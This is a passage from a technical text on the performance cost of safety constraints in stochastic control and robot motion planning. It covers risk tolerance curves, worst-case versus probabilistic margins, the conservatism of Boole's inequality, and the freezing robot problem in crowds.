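To see the cost at every tolerance, a designer can solve the problem for many values of the penalty λ and plot the expected reward of each solution against its violation probability. For the machine, the curve passes through these values:

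| Tolerance | Best expected output | Cost of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 37.8 |
| 0.001 | 12.0 | 35.8 |
| 0.005 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 0.01 | 29.9 | 17.9 |
| 0.05 | 38.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.0956 or more | 47.8 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is the performance gained per additional violation allowed. It is nearly 2,000 units per violation up to a tolerance of 0.00996, about 210 from there to 0.0956, and zero beyond that.

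The marginal cost of safety is a better guide than the average cost. Moving from Fast to Medium provides most of the safety, at about 210 units per failure prevented, while moving from Medium to Slow costs nearly 2,000 units per failure prevented. An owner who considers a breakdown as bad as losing 1,000 units should therefore choose Medium. If she used the average cost, she might choose Slow, because the full move from Fast to Slow costs 37.8 units and prevents 0.0956 failures per job, or about 395 units per failure prevented.

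The slope can also show that a tolerance is too loose. In the Mars landing simulation by Ono and colleagues, λ was about 725 metres under the 1% risk limit. A failed landing therefore carried the same penalty as 725 metres of extra driving, which no space agency would accept. In their path-planning test on 100 maps with randomly placed obstacles, tightening the risk limit from 1% to 0.01% lengthened the planned path by only about 6% on average.

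The measured cost depends on which runs the average includes. In a delivery example by Schmid and colleagues, successful runs cost 21.8 on average under the standard policy, which sometimes gives up near the start, and 19.7 under the policy that minimises only the cost of safe runs. A company that averages over all runs could conclude that safety adds little cost, even though part of the saving comes from deliveries the robot never attempted.

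### Three sources of loss

A controller usually earns less reward than the curve allows. Some of the reward it gives up is due to the owner's safety requirement. The rest is lost to approximations in the method that enforces the requirement and to caution about possible errors in the model, neither of which the owner asked for.

Suppose the machine's owner sets a joint tolerance of 0.05. Her engineer is unsure of the failure risks, so he doubles them to 0.002 for Medium and 0.02 for Fast. He then divides the tolerance equally among the ten shifts, which allows a risk of 0.005 in each. Only Slow and Medium stay within that limit, so he runs Medium in every shift.

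| Policy | Expected output | Additional loss | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without a constraint | 47.81 | | |
| Best within the tolerance | 38.56 | 9.2 | requirement |
| Best if the risks were doubled | 33.24 | 5.3 | caution about the model |
| Best with doubled risks and equal division | 29.87 | 3.4 | approximation |

If the owner blames the tolerance for the whole loss of 17.9 units, she may loosen it, although she could recover 8.7 units without doing so. Correcting the risk estimates first gains nothing on its own, because the true risk of Fast, 0.01, still exceeds the limit of 0.005 per shift. Replacing the equal division with an exact calculation raises output to 33.24 even if the engineer keeps his doubled estimates.

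The engineer's caution was wasteful only in hindsight, because when he chose the policy he did not know that the risks were half of what he feared.

### Margins for the worst case and for almost every case

The performance lost to a safety requirement can differ greatly between tolerating a tiny probability of violation and tolerating none. Suppose a vehicle follows a fixed plan for N steps, and at each step an independent gust moves it 1 metre left or right with equal probability. The planner must choose how far to keep the vehicle from a wall on the right.

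An almost-sure guarantee needs a margin of N metres, because every gust might blow to the right. With a tolerance of δ, a smaller margin m is enough. Let S be the total movement to the right. For any s above zero, Markov's inequality gives

P(S ≥ m) ≤ E(e^(sS)) / e^(sm)

For a single gust, the average of e^(s × movement) is (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/2, which is at most e^(s²/2). The gusts are independent, so their averages multiply and E(e^(sS)) is at most e^(Ns²/2). Choosing s = m/N then gives

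P(S ≥ m) ≤ e^(−m²/(2N))

The right side equals δ when m = √(2N ln(1/δ)). If S is measured after t steps, e^(sS − ts²/2) never rises on average, so by Ville's inequality this margin protects the vehicle at every step of the run.

| Number of steps | Worst case | δ = 0.01 | δ = one in a million | δ = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 10 (formula: 17) | 10 (formula: 20) |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 53 | 64 |
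| 10,000 | 10,000 | 303 | 526 | 644 |

For a tolerance of one in a million, the formula gives a smaller margin than the worst case only for 28 or more steps. Over 10,000 steps, tightening the tolerance from one in a million to one in a billion increases the margin by 22%, while tightening it further to zero multiplies the margin by about 16. A designer who insists on zero here gives up a lot of space to prevent an event that would almost certainly never happen.

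In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) calculate the margin for Gaussian disturbances by multiplying a quantile of the normal distribution by the square root of the sum of the disturbances' squared effects. A worst-case margin for bounded disturbances adds up the effects themselves. Barbosa and Löfberg consider worst-case methods overly conservative because they often ignore how the disturbances are distributed.

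### Gusts with a common cause

The saving depends on gusts cancelling one another. If the wind blows in one random direction for the whole run, the vehicle ends up N metres to the right half the time, so any tolerance below one half requires the full margin of N metres. If each direction lasts 100 steps, a run of 10,000 steps consists of 100 independent movements of 100 metres, and the margin for a tolerance of one in a million is about 5,260 metres instead of 526.

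Even rare correlation between gusts matters when the tolerated risk is tiny. Suppose the gusts are independent except in one run in 100,000, when they all blow the same way. Half of those runs end with the vehicle far to the right, so the risk is at least five in a million, however carefully the engineer calculated the 526-metre margin. To use that margin, she has to be nearly as sure that the gusts are independent as she wants to be that the vehicle is safe.

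If an adversary who wants the vehicle to crash controls the gusts, they will all blow towards the wall, so the designer needs the worst-case margin with no reduction. The worst-case margin is also right when the designer has no grounds for assigning probabilities to the gusts.

### What feedback changes

The vehicle so far has followed a fixed plan, but most real vehicles can steer back. Suppose the controller removes a fixed share of the current deviation at each step before the next gust arrives, so that

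next deviation = a × current deviation + gust

with a between 0 and 1. The deviation can never exceed 1/(1 − a). By the same derivation as before, a margin of √(2 ln(1/δ)/(1 − a²)) is enough at any single step.

| Share of the deviation corrected per step | Worst-case margin | Margin for δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| none, over 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 526 |
| 1% | 100 | 37 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 (formula: 12) |
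| 100% | 1 | 1 (formula: 5) |

Correcting 1% of the deviation at each step reduces the worst-case margin from 10,000 metres to 100, which is less than the margin needed when accepting a tolerance without feedback. With a 10% correction, the almost-sure guarantee needs no more margin than the tolerance does. Comparing fixed plans can therefore greatly exaggerate the performance lost to a hard guarantee.

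Barbosa and Löfberg likewise warn that fixed plans can be excessively conservative or leave the planning problem without a solution. Their method chooses a feedback rule from a precomputed list and simultaneously divides the tolerance among the constraints. With Gaussian disturbances, a rule that responds in proportion to each disturbance will occasionally require more force than any motor can supply, so they also set a tolerance for exceeding the control limits.

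### How much Boole's inequality wastes

The method used to enforce a safety requirement may reduce performance a lot, even when the requirement itself reduces it little. Boole's inequality bounds the probability of a violation by the sum of the risks of the individual steps, and this sum can far exceed the true probability. Schmid and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough comparison, between their exact method and the earlier one by Ono and colleagues, which uses this sum.

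In the second robot example, the robot's penalty is again its squared distance from a point, but the restricted area now lies around that point, so the positions with the lowest penalty are also unsafe.

| Required probability of a safe run | Exact method | Earlier policy, with its true risk calculated | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4,122 | not stated | 5,822 |
| 0.1 | 1,522 | 3,330 | 4,113 |

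The earlier method's cost is 41% higher at a required safety of 0.6 and 170% higher at 0.1. The middle column shows where the excess of 2,591 at 0.1 comes from. About 30% arises because the method overstates the risk of its own policies and so chooses a more cautious one than it needs. The other 70% arises because it penalises every unsafe step, which leads it to worse policies even when their true risk is calculated.

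These examples exaggerate the problem for most safety work, because a system that fails 40% of the time isn't safe. Ono and colleagues tested their method at lower risks, with 10,000 simulated runs for each risk limit. The table shows the number of failures per 10,000 runs.

| Allowed by the risk limit | Implied by the sum of the risks at each step | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 870 | 805 |
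| 100 | 95 | 81 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |

The sum was fairly close to the observed number in all three cases, although six failures are too few for a precise estimate. Ono and colleagues cite a result that, if failures at different steps are independent, the sum overstates the true probability of failure by an amount on the order of the tolerance squared. For example, ten independent risks of 0.001 add up to 0.01, while the true probability of at least one failure is 0.00996.

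Independence is a strong assumption here too. If every violation lasts 20 steps, the sum of the per-step probabilities is 20 times the true probability of a violation, so a tolerance of 0.01 effectively becomes 0.0005. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the sum grows without limit as the planner adds checkpoints along the same path, whatever the true risk. Suppose a robot passes close to a pillar for one second, with a collision probability of 0.005 at each moment. Ten checkpoints give a sum of 0.05 and a thousand give 5, so a planner with enough checkpoints would reject every path.

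The approximation can also make a solvable problem look impossible. In the earlier two-policy example by Schmid and colleagues, the policy with a violation probability of 0.1 has a sum of 0.3, while the one with a violation probability of 0.2 has a sum of 0.2. No penalty λ therefore makes the method choose the safer policy. With a tolerance of 0.15, the safer policy meets the requirement, but the method reports that no policy does.

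This cannot happen if some policy is safe with probability one. Over N steps, a run with a violation has at least one unsafe step and at most N, so

P(violation) ≤ expected number of unsafe steps ≤ N × P(violation)

If a policy has zero probability of a violation, its expected number of violations is also zero, so it satisfies the approximate constraint too. The two methods therefore agree at zero tolerance whenever the almost-sure guarantee can be met.

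How the planner divides the tolerance also affects the loss. With a tolerance of 0.05, an equal division limits the machine's operator to Medium in all ten shifts, for 29.87 units. If she instead assigns 0.01 to each of the last four shifts and 0.001 to each of the other six, she uses 0.046 in total and can run Fast in those four, for 37.54 units. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) reallocates risk between points on a robot's path for the same reason. But *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) states that splitting a joint constraint tends to be quite conservative in practice even with the best division, and that searching for that division often makes the problem intractable.

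How much dividing the tolerance enlarges the margin also depends on the tails of the uncertainty. Suppose a designer divides her tolerance equally among 10,000 events that always happen together, so no division was needed. With the margin formula above and a tolerance of one in a million, her margin is 1.29 times as large as it needs to be, and this factor approaches 1 as the tolerance shrinks. If the probability of a disturbance larger than z falls only as 1/z³, the factor is about 21.5 at every tolerance. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) analyses this approximation at very high reliability and also finds different limits for light and heavy tails.

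### The robot that stops in a crowd

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a well-known case of excessive caution, which it calls the "freezing robot" problem. When a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions alone would not ensure that a robot can find a path through a dense crowd. Uncertainty does make planning harder, because the further ahead the robot predicts, the more places each pedestrian might be, until the possible positions fill the room. But no planner can expect to do better than one that knows exactly where everyone will walk, and in a dense crowd even that planner may find no gap, because the model assumes that people walk as if the robot were not there. Trautman and Patel reproduce this argument in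 *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*.

People in a crowd adjust their paths to make room for one another, and a robot whose model leaves this out is too cautious. If people walk towards a one-metre-wide robot with gaps of 80 centimetres between them, such a robot finds no way through, even with perfect predictions of their paths. Assuming that everyone will give way would be dangerous, because the robot would then plan as though it controlled the crowd. Trautman and Krause instead treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicted everyone's movements jointly.

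Trautman and Patel also report later trials in real crowds. A planner without a model of cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for a planner with one. Part of this gap arose because the cooperative planner faced dense crowds less often. If it had faced the same mix of densities as the other planner, with its failure rate at each density unchanged, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. That is still about half the other planner's rate, so here the more accurate model also improved safety. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners consistently failed. Human operators steering the robot remotely did better than the planners at every density.

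The problem also occurs in thinner crowds. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites a study in which performance fell by a factor of three at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre. Another study found that robots stopped completely only at densities of 0.55 and above. The 2024 paper argues for broadening the definition of the problem to include robots that creep forward too cautiously or push in too fast.

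More recent evidence weakens the case for relying on cooperation. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, observed 80 people at one site in the United States and one in France. In each session, two people built block towers in a cramped workspace while a robot drove between the workstations. Every pair worked with five versions of the robot, ranging from one that ignored people to one that planned its path and theirs jointly.

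People often did not return the robot's cooperation, and the models that assumed cooperation did no better than simpler ones. The usual measure of prediction error was also a poor predictor of how well the robot navigated. When the robot moved more efficiently, the people around it often moved less efficiently and were less comfortable. A designer who measures only the robot's performance could therefore believe that a method had reduced the performance lost to safety when it had shifted the loss to other people.

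### Recovering performance under the same requirement

When the exact method is practical, it removes the performance loss caused by Boole's inequality, and Schmid and colleagues found it slightly faster than the earlier method. Otherwise, a designer can use the approximate planner and estimate the true violation probability of its policies by simulation. The designer can then raise the planner's internal risk limit until the estimate, with an allowance for sampling error, reaches the real tolerance. This recovers the performance lost by overstating the risk, but not the performance lost by choosing worse policies.

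Better estimates reduce the loss from caution. Suppose the machine's operator has a tolerance of 0.01 and uses a 95% upper confidence limit for the risk of Medium. If her records show 10 failures in 10,000 shifts, the limit is about 0.0017, so she can use Medium in five of the ten shifts and expects about 20.0 units. With 100 failures in 100,000 shifts, the limit falls to about 0.0012, so she can use Medium in eight shifts and expects 25.9 units. She gains 5.9 units per job without changing the tolerance. But the larger set of records includes 90 more broken machines, so collecting it makes sense mainly when those machines were going to run anyway.

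A fallback action can enlarge the safe kernel. The cart's kernel became empty once disturbances of ±2 were possible. If the operator fits an anchor that holds the cart in place for one step, whatever the disturbance, every position from 1 to 9 is in the kernel, because she can always drop the anchor. At least one ordinary push is also permitted at positions 2 to 8, but only the anchor is permitted at 1 and 9, so a cart that reaches either end has to stay there.

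If the cart starts at 5 and the operator pushes it towards 5 whenever she can, it takes at least three large disturbances to reach an end. The chance of that within 1,000 steps is below one in a billion. The anchor replaces the tiny chance of a violation with a tiny chance that the job stops early, so the operator loses almost no performance. The guarantee now depends on the anchor never slipping, which an engineer can test more easily than the size of every possible disturbance.

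Replanning helps when the decision maker learns more along the way. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018) describes policies that can use any amount of prior or learned information while guaranteeing that the robot never collides. One way to keep this guarantee while replanning is to accept a new plan only if it ends in a safe stop within the area already known to be clear, and otherwise to carry out the stop in the previous plan.

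Ignoring reaction time, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared and meets only stationary obstacles can stop within 20 metres from 51 km/h and within 50 metres from 80 km/h. A driver who sets one speed for a whole route on which visibility may drop to 20 metres has to drive at 51 km/h. If she adjusts her speed to what she can see, and slows down in time for each change, she can drive at 80 km/h wherever the next 50 metres are clear, with the same guarantee. If some risk of violating the safety constraint is allowed, the planner must also track the remaining risk budget, so that each new plan stays within it.
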